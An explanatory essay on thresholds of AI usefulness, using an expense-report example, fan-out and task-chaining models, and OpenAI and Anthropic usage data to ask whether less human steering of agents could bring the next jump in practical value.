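# Which AI capabilities could bring the next jump in practical usefulness

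## What is a threshold of usefulness, and which have been crossed?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since 2022 they have improved fairly steadily on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Their practical use appears to have grown less evenly. In the first half of 2026, for example, many companies began giving whole tasks to AI systems they had previously used mostly to answer questions.

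A threshold of usefulness is a level of capability, reliability or cost at which a use that was not worthwhile becomes worthwhile for many people. Capability here means what a system can do in a test, and usefulness means what people gain by using it, minus the time and money they spend on it. If such thresholds exist, a small improvement in capability can bring a large change in use, and it makes sense to ask which improvement will do so next.

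### The basic terms

An employee returns from a business trip with a folder of receipts, some in a foreign currency, and has to fill in an expense form on her company's website. A chatbot can explain the company's rules if she pastes them in, but she still has to open the receipts, type the amounts and submit the form. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or files. Given the folder, it opens the receipts, looks up the exchange rate, fills in the form and asks for her approval. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, a technology journalist describes handing expense reports, email and hair appointments to agents.

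The line between the two is blurred. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied usage data from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and an agent called Codex. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex and 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT used at least one outside tool.

A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, memory, checks and instructions for continuing. When the model requests the third receipt, the harness opens the file, returns the contents, records that this receipt is done and prompts the model to continue. The same model can therefore do much better or worse work in a different harness.

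Steering is everything a person does to keep an agent on course after giving it a task: correcting, answering, redirecting, restarting. Each such act is an intervention. If the agent asks whether the hotel breakfast counts as a meal, the employee's answer is an intervention. Review is the checking she does after the agent reports that it has finished, when she compares the form with the receipts. Review should be counted separately from steering, because an agent that runs for a day without asking a question may produce more work than anyone can check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

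### Three ways to cross a threshold

One way to cross a threshold is for the success rate to rise above what the use requires. Suppose the expense form has ten fields and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. Only 35% of its forms (0.9 to the power of ten) will then be free of errors. At 98% per field, 82% will be. Suppose also that checking a form takes the employee ten minutes and redoing a faulty one by hand takes twenty. With the weaker agent she spends an average of 10 + 0.65 × 20 = 23 minutes on each form, three more than if she filled it in herself. With the better one she spends 10 + 0.18 × 20 = 13.6 minutes, which saves her 6.4.

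Researchers have had a similar argument about the models themselves. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some abilities seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew, and that Schaeffer and colleagues then argued that the suddenness may partly reflect non-linear scoring, such as a test that gives no credit for a near miss. A finance department that sends back any form with a mistake scores work the same way, so the jump is real for the employee even if a test with partial credit would show gradual improvement.

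An AI system can also become cheaper than the alternative without becoming more capable. If one run of the agent costs more than twenty minutes of the employee's wages, her company has little reason to pay for it, but it may do so if the price halves. A company can also decide that AI it already uses is no longer worth the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern over cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". By November 2026, some companies were cutting back on their AI spending, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*.

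The remaining way is to remove a person from a chain of steps. If an agent can read receipts and compute the totals but can't enter them on the company's website, an employee still has to wait for the totals and enter them herself. Each step the agent masters saves her a little typing, but once it can do the last one, she no longer needs to be there, and a whole department's reports can be processed overnight. Johnston and colleagues cite work by Demirer and colleagues that found the largest productivity gains where AI could carry out an unbroken chain of activities.

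Crossing a threshold of usefulness doesn't guarantee a visible jump in use. Each person's gain from using AI rises gradually through zero, so it is tiny when they first cross their threshold. Total use jumps only if many people have similar thresholds, or if one missing ability holds back many uses at once. Where thresholds vary widely, steady progress in capability produces steady growth in use.

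### The jumps usually named

Sequoia Capital's *2026* gives a simple history in which knowledge arrived with ChatGPT in 2022, reasoning with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, and the ability to keep working at a problem with coding agents around the start of 2026. The essay presents an investor's view and contains no measurements. Sequoia helped lead an investment round in Anthropic a few months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

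Much of the ability behind the chatbots of 2022 already existed. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. Developers then added alignment training, which, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses dialogues that people have written or annotated to teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Anyone could now type a request in ordinary words. Altman announced a million users five days after ChatGPT's launch. People used it largely for consultation. A study by Chatterji and colleagues, cited by Johnston and colleagues, classed nearly half of all prompts as "asking". Our traveller could use it to find out the rules for her form, and then fill it in herself.

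Reasoning models date from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make models work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Such a model is better able to notice that the receipts do not add up to the total on the card statement. The evidence of a jump is much stronger for capability than for use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that its capability index for frontier models rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly when reasoning models came in. No equally sharp change in use stands out at that date. More likely, reasoning made the next step possible, since an agent has to recognise its own mistakes before anyone can leave it to work alone.

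Coding agents improved partly through training and partly through changes to the harness. Zhang and colleagues write that early agents were fragile, and that one badly formed command or failed tool call could derail everything after it. Later systems worked in a persistent workspace with files, logs and permissions, reused stored procedures called skills, and checked the final state of the work. Software was a natural place to start because its outputs are comparatively easy to verify, as Johnston and colleagues point out.

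The evidence of a jump in use is much stronger here. Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Among people in outside organisations who used either ChatGPT or Codex, the share who had used Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025, according to Axios, to 17.3% in June 2026. Users also gave Codex bigger tasks. In a sample of individual users, the share who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A model estimated those durations, and The Next Web points out that every statistic in the study comes from the company that sells Codex.

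Anthropic's figures suggest the same, though the company has the same conflict of interest. Its coding agent, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in February 2026, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest driver of the company's growth. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

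### A steady index beside a steep rise in use

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Globaia, which charts the data, the scale is linear but arbitrary, with Epoch setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI says the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The individual scores show no change of pace at the end of 2025. The best score rose 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is just under 15 points a year in both periods.

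Revenue looks very different. Anthropic reports a run rate, which The Business Times says is a yearly figure projected from 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions. The Next Web put it at $4 billion in July 2025 and over $9 billion by January 2026. By late May it was $47 billion. Willison (2026) finds that number credible because the company gave it to investors, and misleading them would be fraud.

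| | Best index score to date | Anthropic's run rate | Organisations' users on Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 150.0 (August) | $4bn (July) | just above 0% (August) |
| Turn of the year | 155.1 (December) | over $9bn (January) | no figure |
| Late spring 2026 | 162.5 (June) | $47bn (May) | 17.3% (June) |

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of units, because revenue grows exponentially while the index grows linearly. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, to put them on a roughly linear scale before comparing them with its index. The index can therefore rise in a straight line while task length, which is closer to what customers pay for, doubles repeatedly.

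The accounts also make the break look less sudden. Growth rates in Business Standard and in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) imply that Anthropic took in about $0.2 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $0.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Revenue was therefore already doubling every quarter a year before the surge. It then grew faster, but not vastly faster, from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second. In the third quarter it rose 47%, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. If he is right, one company's revenue partly reflects customers moving between rivals.

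This may have been adoption catching up with what the models could already do, rather than a threshold. Johnston and colleagues make the best argument for adoption. They reason that if use depended on capability alone, it should look similar wherever the same model is available. Yet fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, against 17.3% in organisations and nearly everyone at OpenAI. Access to files, habits of review and managers' expectations seem to explain much of the difference. During the same months, OpenAI also released desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan, which would have raised the number of users with no change in the model. The study compares this to the electrification of factories, where owners first replaced one central steam engine with one central electric motor and gained little until they rearranged the floor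 around small motors, decades later.

Firms differ in the same way. *Enterprise signals* reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers by usage now generate 8.3 times as much output per active person as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. That gap would not obviously have widened if the technology had become worthwhile for everyone at once.

However, adoption alone does not explain the timing well. Anthropic's revenue run rate took about six months to rise from $4 billion to $9 billion, then multiplied sevenfold by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 shortly before the surge, scored 149.97 on the index, level with GPT-5 from August. This general score did not capture whatever made customers buy so much more, but an improvement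 in keeping a piece of software work on track could explain it. Most likely, agents did cross a threshold in programming around the turn of 2026, and much of the growth since has come from people and firms learning to use them.

Spending is also a poor measure of usefulness. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, cited by Axios, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Studies of what firms produce measure usefulness more directly.

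### Candidates for the next jump

In *AI in 2026*, a December review of the year, Shivam expects the next agents to handle longer tasks and work across more applications with less human intervention.

- With less steering, the employee could hand over her receipts and turn to other work, and on one influential argument this is the main barrier, which most of the other candidates would help to lower.
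- Agents able to complete longer tasks could take on projects that now occupy a skilled person for days or weeks.
- Greater reliability would mean that an agent succeeds consistently at what it can already do, and fails in predictable and limited ways when it fails.
- Stronger reasoning would let agents solve problems that now defeat them however often they try.
- Better judgement would help them to choose what is worth doing and to recognise good work where no quick test decides.
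- Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, would let an agent improve with experience after deployment, as a new colleague does.
- Skilled computer use, the operation of ordinary software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, would open up the many programs that offer agents no other way in.
- An agent that acted on its own initiative would notice the receipts in the inbox and prepare the form before anyone asked.
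- It may also be that no single capability is the barrier, because different kinds of work wait on different things, some of them outside the AI system altogether.

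## Why might less human steering make AI much more useful?

After her trip, the employee has a bigger job than the expense form. Her manager wants a written comparison of the suppliers she visited, which would take her a full working day. She can give the job to an agent, but the case for reducing steering begins with how much of her day she will still spend on it.

### Human time in a single task

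She has to brief the agent, steer it while it works and review what it produces. If the result is unusable, she also has to write the comparison herself. On average, then:

human time = b + kc + v + (1 − p)H

The briefing takes b hours, each of k interventions takes c hours, and the review takes v hours. The agent succeeds with probability p, and she would need H hours to do the task alone. The numbers are invented for illustration. The example assumes that her review catches every failure and that a failed attempt produces nothing she can use.

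Suppose the job takes eight hours by hand, the briefing and each intervention take 15 minutes, and the review takes an hour. With an agent that needs ten interventions and succeeds 70% of the time, she spends an average of 0.25 + 2.5 + 1 + 2.4 = 6.15 hours per job, where the 2.4 hours is the average time spent redoing failed jobs by hand. She finishes these jobs 1.3 times as fast as before, which may not justify the effort of learning to use the agent.

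| Interventions | Chance of success | Her time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 6.15 h | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 70% | 3.90 h | 2.1 times |
| 0 | 70% | 3.65 h | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 95% | 4.15 h | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 95% | 1.90 h | 4.2 times |
| 0 | 95% | 1.65 h | 4.8 times |

Reducing steering alone can speed her up only so much. At a 70% success rate, she is only 2.2 times as fast even with an agent that never needs steering, because redoing the failures takes an average of 2.4 hours per job. The same cut in steering helps more when the success rate is higher. Going from ten interventions to one takes her from 1.3 to 2.1 times her old speed at 70%, and from 1.9 to 4.2 times at 95%.

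By then the hour of review takes up more than half of her remaining time. Cutting the review to half an hour would make her 5.7 times as fast, a bigger gain than removing the last intervention.

An agent can also ask fewer questions by guessing the answers, which can lower its success rate. On these numbers, if it cut its interventions from ten to one, its success rate could fall from 70% to 42% before she was worse off. But the formula leaves out the harm if a bad comparison leads her company to sign with the wrong supplier, which would make the trade much worse.

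In the formula, each intervention removed saves her the same fifteen minutes, so the benefit grows steadily. At a 70% success rate, the agent becomes worth using when interventions drop from eighteen to seventeen, and it then saves her six minutes. A large jump in usefulness would have to come from something else, such as what she can do while the agent works without her.

### One person and many agents

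If the agent works alone for long enough, she can start a second one. Researchers who study how people control robots have a measure for this, called fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress while its operator ignores it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time she needs to deal with it when she returns. For agents:

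agents per person = (time between interventions + handling time) ÷ handling time

If an agent works for fifteen minutes between interventions and each intervention takes five minutes, one person can run (15 + 5) ÷ 5 = 4 agents. If it works for two hours between interventions, she can run 25. The large estimates of the gains from less steering come from this increase, because her output could grow with the number of agents as well as with the time she saves on each job. Halving the time each intervention takes would help as much as doubling the time between interventions, since either change would raise the 25 to 49.

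Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with a closely related formula. Eight people at a time raced to find ten targets in a simulated maze, with up to eighteen robots each and cash prizes for the fastest. The robots had the same controls and differed only in how they dealt with obstacles. People kept an average of 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles. The time a robot stayed active after a command more than tripled, while the effort per interaction hardly changed. But Olsen and Wood calculated that effort from the other two measurements, so the result shows that the formula is consistent without independently confirming it.

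The experiments also showed two complications that probably apply to AI agents. First, people often redirected a robot well before it got stuck, because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust it to cope. A longer neglect time in a test therefore adds little until users trust it. Second, when the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the number that people could keep active fell from 2.54 to 0.89, because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner. An agent that works twice as fast may likewise come back with its next question in half the time, so the employee would finish each job sooner but couldn't run as many at once.

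Twenty-five agents is also optimistic because handling time tends to rise with the number of agents. The person has to decide which agent to help next and then remember what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that regaining this context limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots become. If our employee needs fifteen minutes instead of five to catch up on each supplier's prices and delivery terms, they can handle only nine agents.

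The formula also uses averages, so it ignores the delays that occur when several agents need attention at the same time. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) notes that researchers have studied such bottlenecks with robots. If the employee's four agents took perfect turns, three would always be working while she dealt with the fourth. In a standard queueing model, where working spells and handling times vary at random, an average of about 2.4 would be working.

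Reviewing the agents' work limits her even more, and fan-out doesn't include review time. If 25 agents each finished one supplier comparison a day, she would have 25 hours of reading to do every day. Even with one intervention per job and a 95% success rate, each comparison takes 1.9 hours of her time, so she can complete about four a day no matter how many agents she could keep busy.

### Steps that run without a check

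The employee could partly avoid this limit by checking less often. The comparison involves collecting the prices, converting them to one currency and writing up the results. If she lets the agent finish all three steps before she checks its work, she makes one check instead of three.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model of this choice. A firm can have a person do a step by hand, or have AI do it and a person check the result. It can also let AI do several consecutive steps, which the paper calls a chain, with a person checking only the last. If the chain fails, the AI runs it again and the person checks again. The expected human time is therefore:

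human time for a chain = time for one check ÷ probability that every step succeeds

One of their examples has three steps. The paper gives no unit of time, so call it minutes.

| Step | By hand | Checking the AI's work | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 min | 25 min | 95% |
| Second | 6 min | 3.5 min | 30% |
| Third | 8 min | 4 min | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two are faster by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4 ÷ 0.9 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 minutes. AI is bad at the second step, and a person would do it faster, but the firm still does better to give it to AI because handing it to a person would break the chain. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which takes as long to check as to do but doesn't need checking within the chain.

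This chain fails about three times in four, but it still saves time because the person spends only four minutes checking each failed result. That depends on the strong assumption that checking the final output takes no longer than checking the last step alone and still reveals a mistake made at any earlier point. Demirer and colleagues argue that chaining still saves time with longer checks, as long as each added step lengthens the check by less time than the step would take on its own. In this example, the chain stops saving time once a check takes more than about nine minutes. Checking a supplier comparison could easily take longer than that. If the agent copied a price wrongly at the start, it would look normal in the finished table, and the employee would have to go back to the original quotation to find the mistake.

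The model does produce thresholds. In a second example, one step is hard for AI and one is easy, and AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI, and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm gives the AI the easy step, and the time falls slowly to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, it has the AI do both steps in a row, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. The last 0.08 of quality therefore saves about 6.3 minutes, while the 0.42 before it saves about 3.7.

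In this example, the value of the next small improvement becomes nearly thirty times as large at 0.92. Human time doesn't suddenly drop there, since both arrangements take equally long at that point. The exact multiple means little, because it depends on how hard the example makes the hard step. But the pattern would look much like a jump to a firm that had seen small returns from several generations of models and then large ones from the next.

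The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If good and bad steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are consecutive, the firm chains them and the job takes about 24 minutes. Making an agent independent at one step may therefore gain nothing if a person has to take over at the next.

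Economists call work of this kind O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. Because the quality of each step multiplies the others, fixing a weak step helps most when the rest are already good. Suppose a job has ten steps and one succeeds half the time. Making that step perfect raises the success rate of the whole job by 50 percentage points if the other nine never fail, but by only 19 points if each of them succeeds 90% of the time.

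In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb conclude from a model of this type that even when the technology improves smoothly, firms automate in discrete steps and may have to automate several tasks together. They also find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because more depends on the tasks people still do.

There is limited evidence that firms already work this way. Demirer and colleagues combined task lists for 872 occupations with records of what people use Claude for. Steps done with AI tended to be next to one another, in runs that averaged 1.45 steps, longer than chance would produce. A language model had ordered the tasks, so the researchers repeated the test on business processes whose order practitioners had documented. Runs there averaged 1.16 steps, again longer than chance would produce. After accounting for the type of occupation or activity, a step was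 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if a neighbouring step was too.

The researchers present these as associations rather than effects. The data also don't test the theory directly, because the records do not show whether a person checked the work between one AI step and the next. Two neighbouring steps could count as a run even if someone had checked each of them. The clustering fits the model, but it would also appear if similar tasks tend to follow one another. Because the runs average fewer than two steps, most are too short to have had an unchecked step inside them.

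### Why the gains might be smooth

A serious objection to expecting a jump from less human steering is that an agent's failures matter much less if it can try again. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a quick automatic test shows whether each attempt worked. With five independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can therefore make agents more reliable by paying for more attempts, until a person would be cheaper. A better model would need fewer attempts and so lower the company's bill, but the company would already be using agents for the work.

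People can also take over part of the work. Suppose a company processes a thousand expense reports a month, each taking twenty minutes by hand, and uses an agent that sets aside the ones it can't handle. If the agent handles 90% of them, the staff spend 33 hours a month on the rest. At 95% they spend 17 hours, and at 99% about three. Each percentage point saves the same 3.3 hours.

On this view, rare difficulties are not worth much effort to eliminate. Perhaps once in a hundred hours of work, an agent faces a decision that requires long-range planning. Far more often, it gets stuck on a small, unfamiliar problem and can't tell what a correct solution would look like. As long as a person has to be on call for these common failures, that person can make the rare decisions too. Better planning would then remove only a small part of the human steering, and full automation might never repay its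 cost.

The objection is convincing for the expense reports, because a person can pick one up without knowing about the rest and an error in one does not spread to the others. It is weaker where those conditions fail. If the agent has misunderstood the briefing, five attempts may all contain the same mistake. A step that sends a payment may be impossible to undo. A person who takes over the supplier comparison in its sixth hour first has to work out what the agent has done so far. Demirer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their analysis of how firms divide work between people. A finished design or a signed-off specification is easy to pass on, but someone who takes over partway through a piece of work has to reconstruct its context.

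Repeated attempts don't remove the thresholds by themselves either. In the chaining model, the AI already tries again until it succeeds, but the value of better AI still jumps because a person has to check every attempt. For the gains to be smooth, checking must also take little effort or be automatic. Software often comes close to this because an agent can run the tests without anyone watching, but there is no such test for a comparison of suppliers.

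### Removing the person altogether

Even if each earlier reduction in steering brings only a modest gain, eliminating the last need for it could bring a much larger one. Suppose a small hotel wants an agent to answer guests' messages at night. Someone has to stay up whether the agent needs help ten times a night or only once, at a time nobody can predict. Going from ten interventions to one therefore saves the hotel very little, while going from one to none saves a whole night's wages. The formula for human time misses this because it leaves out the hours someone spends waiting to intervene.

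A large hotel group would not see the same jump, because a few night staff could cover hundreds of hotels and the group would need fewer of them as the agents improved. Removing the last human intervention therefore matters most to small users, who can't share staff with anyone else, and in work where a question can't wait until morning. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds something similar for jobs in general. While technology improves smoothly, firms save little by moving tasks from one job to another. They reorganise in discrete steps when the number of jobs changes, or when standard interfaces make it easier to divide the work.

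Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, defines milestones for whole industries by what would happen if all the people left.

- Adequacy is the point at which the machines in a sector could first produce anything at all on their own. In every major sector so far, removing the people would stop production completely. Farm machinery has raised harvests enormously, but without people it would just stand in the fields.
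- Parity is the point at which removing the AI systems would slow a sector's progress more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many important parts of the work.
- Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would raise productivity. Chess has reached it, since a human partner can now only agree with the computer or make its play worse.

Adequacy is a difference in kind, because a sector either can or cannot run without people. But reaching it would not bring a jump in usefulness, since removing the people would still cause a catastrophic loss of output and nobody would do it. Planned Obsolescence makes this point about AI research, where it expects adequacy within a couple of years and says it would not be very surprising if it had already arrived. Tens of thousands of agents working alone might produce huge amounts of bad code and still advance the field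 slightly over years. No company would run its research that way, so AI research could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

The larger effects would come later. Planned Obsolescence guesses that AI research could reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, because at parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. This is one person's forecast, and the end point is disputed. In the joint interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra expects AI systems that could sustain themselves without people fairly soon, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never exist.

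The benefit of removing the last person from a job also depends on whether anyone wants more of the work. Suppose an eight-hour job now takes one hour of a person's time. Automation has already saved seven hours, and removing her can save only one more. If the company needs a fixed number of these jobs, as it does with expense reports, it already has most of the benefit. If it wants a hundred times as many, as a laboratory might with computer experiments, the hour she spends on each one limits how many it can do. Without that limit, the company could do more until it ran short of computing power or of questions worth asking.

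A company might therefore see a jump in usefulness when it stops needing a person for work that it wants far more of, especially if the remaining interventions were urgent or hard to schedule. This would happen some time after agents could first finish the work alone. Our employee can sensibly stop reading the supplier comparisons when the mistakes she would catch cost less than the hour she spends looking for them. For a large contract, that will be long after an agent first completes a comparison without her help.

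## How much steering do AI agents still need?

Most evidence on steering comes from the companies that sell agents, because they have the records of what people typed while an agent was working. OpenAI has published a detailed account of its research staff, who give much of their work to coding agents.

### Two reports on OpenAI's researchers

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI grouped its researchers' tasks by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, where tasks are about as long as the supplier comparison.

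"Over half" of tasks could mean very different amounts of steering. If interventions come at random and average 0.7 per task, about half of tasks have at least one. If they average three per task, 95% do. The employee could leave her desk for most of the day at the first average, but probably not at the second.

In November OpenAI published a second report under the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how many tasks agents completed on their own.

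| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. They still failed or had help on about two-thirds of the longer ones.

This rise in the unaided success rate is weaker evidence than it seems that agents need less steering, because the rate doesn't distinguish jobs that agents used to fail even with help from jobs they used to finish with help. The new successes may include both. An agent that can now write a comparison unaided saves the employee eight hours of writing if it used to fail even with help, but only a few interventions of fifteen minutes each if it used to finish with her help.

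Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Three of the rates in the table come from OpenAI's report, and the two for technical questions and building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running a finished model.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
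|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Across broader categories of work, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of infrastructure building between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The kinds of work with low success rates mostly produce something that has to run correctly inside a large existing system, which may be why agents fail at them more often. A low success rate at one step also limits which multi-step tasks a researcher can hand over. An agent asked to launch a run and then monitor it would do both successfully without her help only about 28% of the time (0.35 × 0.79),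 assuming the two rates are independent.

Researchers have nevertheless begun running many agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds ran at least four at a time and over 10% ran at least sixteen, iXBT reports. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours a day, or roughly two agents running around the clock.

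These figures may overstate fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage at once. OpenAI's September count of simultaneous agents included subagents, which an agent starts by itself to do parts of its job, so a researcher with sixteen agents running may be steering only one or two. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also points out, about an earlier OpenAI figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, that running time doesn't measure output. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as many hours to the total as one that solves the problem.

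Agents that need this much help can still be very valuable. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September.

### How far the success rates can be trusted

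For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges how a task turned out, instead of having people check thousands of sessions by hand. It measured difficulty by estimated human time. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two reports can't be joined into one series.

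OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain in September, so the reported share of tasks that agents completed alone could be far off. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents complete 32 alone, fail or need help on 38, and leave 30 with no clear result. The reported rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on the 30 unclear cases. Some apparent successes may also be doubtful, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix.

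A larger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and they may have chosen differently in October than in March. OpenAI warns that this could explain part of the improvement, as Infobae notes. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on inference-code jobs, and researchers give them nothing else. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the jobs to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, although the agents are no better at either kind of work. That increase is about as large as the ones OpenAI reported.

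The mix of work did shift partly in this direction. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably, and agents later had their highest success rates on these tasks. Researchers probably used to ask colleagues some of the technical questions they now ask agents. OpenAI writes that attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and that one team stopped holding them.

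Researchers also began to delegate more long and high-level tasks, as Codex users outside the company did, which would have pushed the success rate down. Comparing tasks of similar length only partly corrects for this, because four hours of watching a run and four hours of debugging are not equally hard for an agent. Models also improved on fixed tests during these months, so some of the rise in the success rate is probably real, but the published rates don't show how much.

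The success rates could also make agents look worse than they are. Researchers sometimes give them ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the tools the agents depend on sometimes break. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures for both problems and still estimates that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. For similar data from Google, he estimates about nine minutes. If he is roughly right, a researcher who can tolerate one failure in five still has to divide most of her work into small pieces or supervise the agent closely.

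### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works with people in general by measuring turns. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and that barely changed over several months. The median is a poor measure of how long the agent could continue alone, because many requests are small enough to finish in that time. The longest turns are more informative. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

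Anthropic argues that users could already leave its models to work alone for longer than they do. It points out that turn length rose smoothly, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. It also cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison is loose, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, while turn length is the time the agent runs. The smooth rise is better evidence, but improved models could still have caused it, because people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would spread out any jump. If Anthropic is right, some steering is a habit that could decline even if models don't improve.

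People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

These two changes are consistent, because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Counting only interruptions would therefore make experienced users appear to steer more, even if they spend much less time supervising. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

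Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. If each intervention takes fifteen minutes, 2.1 fewer would save about half an hour per session. This is better evidence of a fall in steering than a success rate is, because it counts the interventions themselves. But the staff chose their own tasks, and Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

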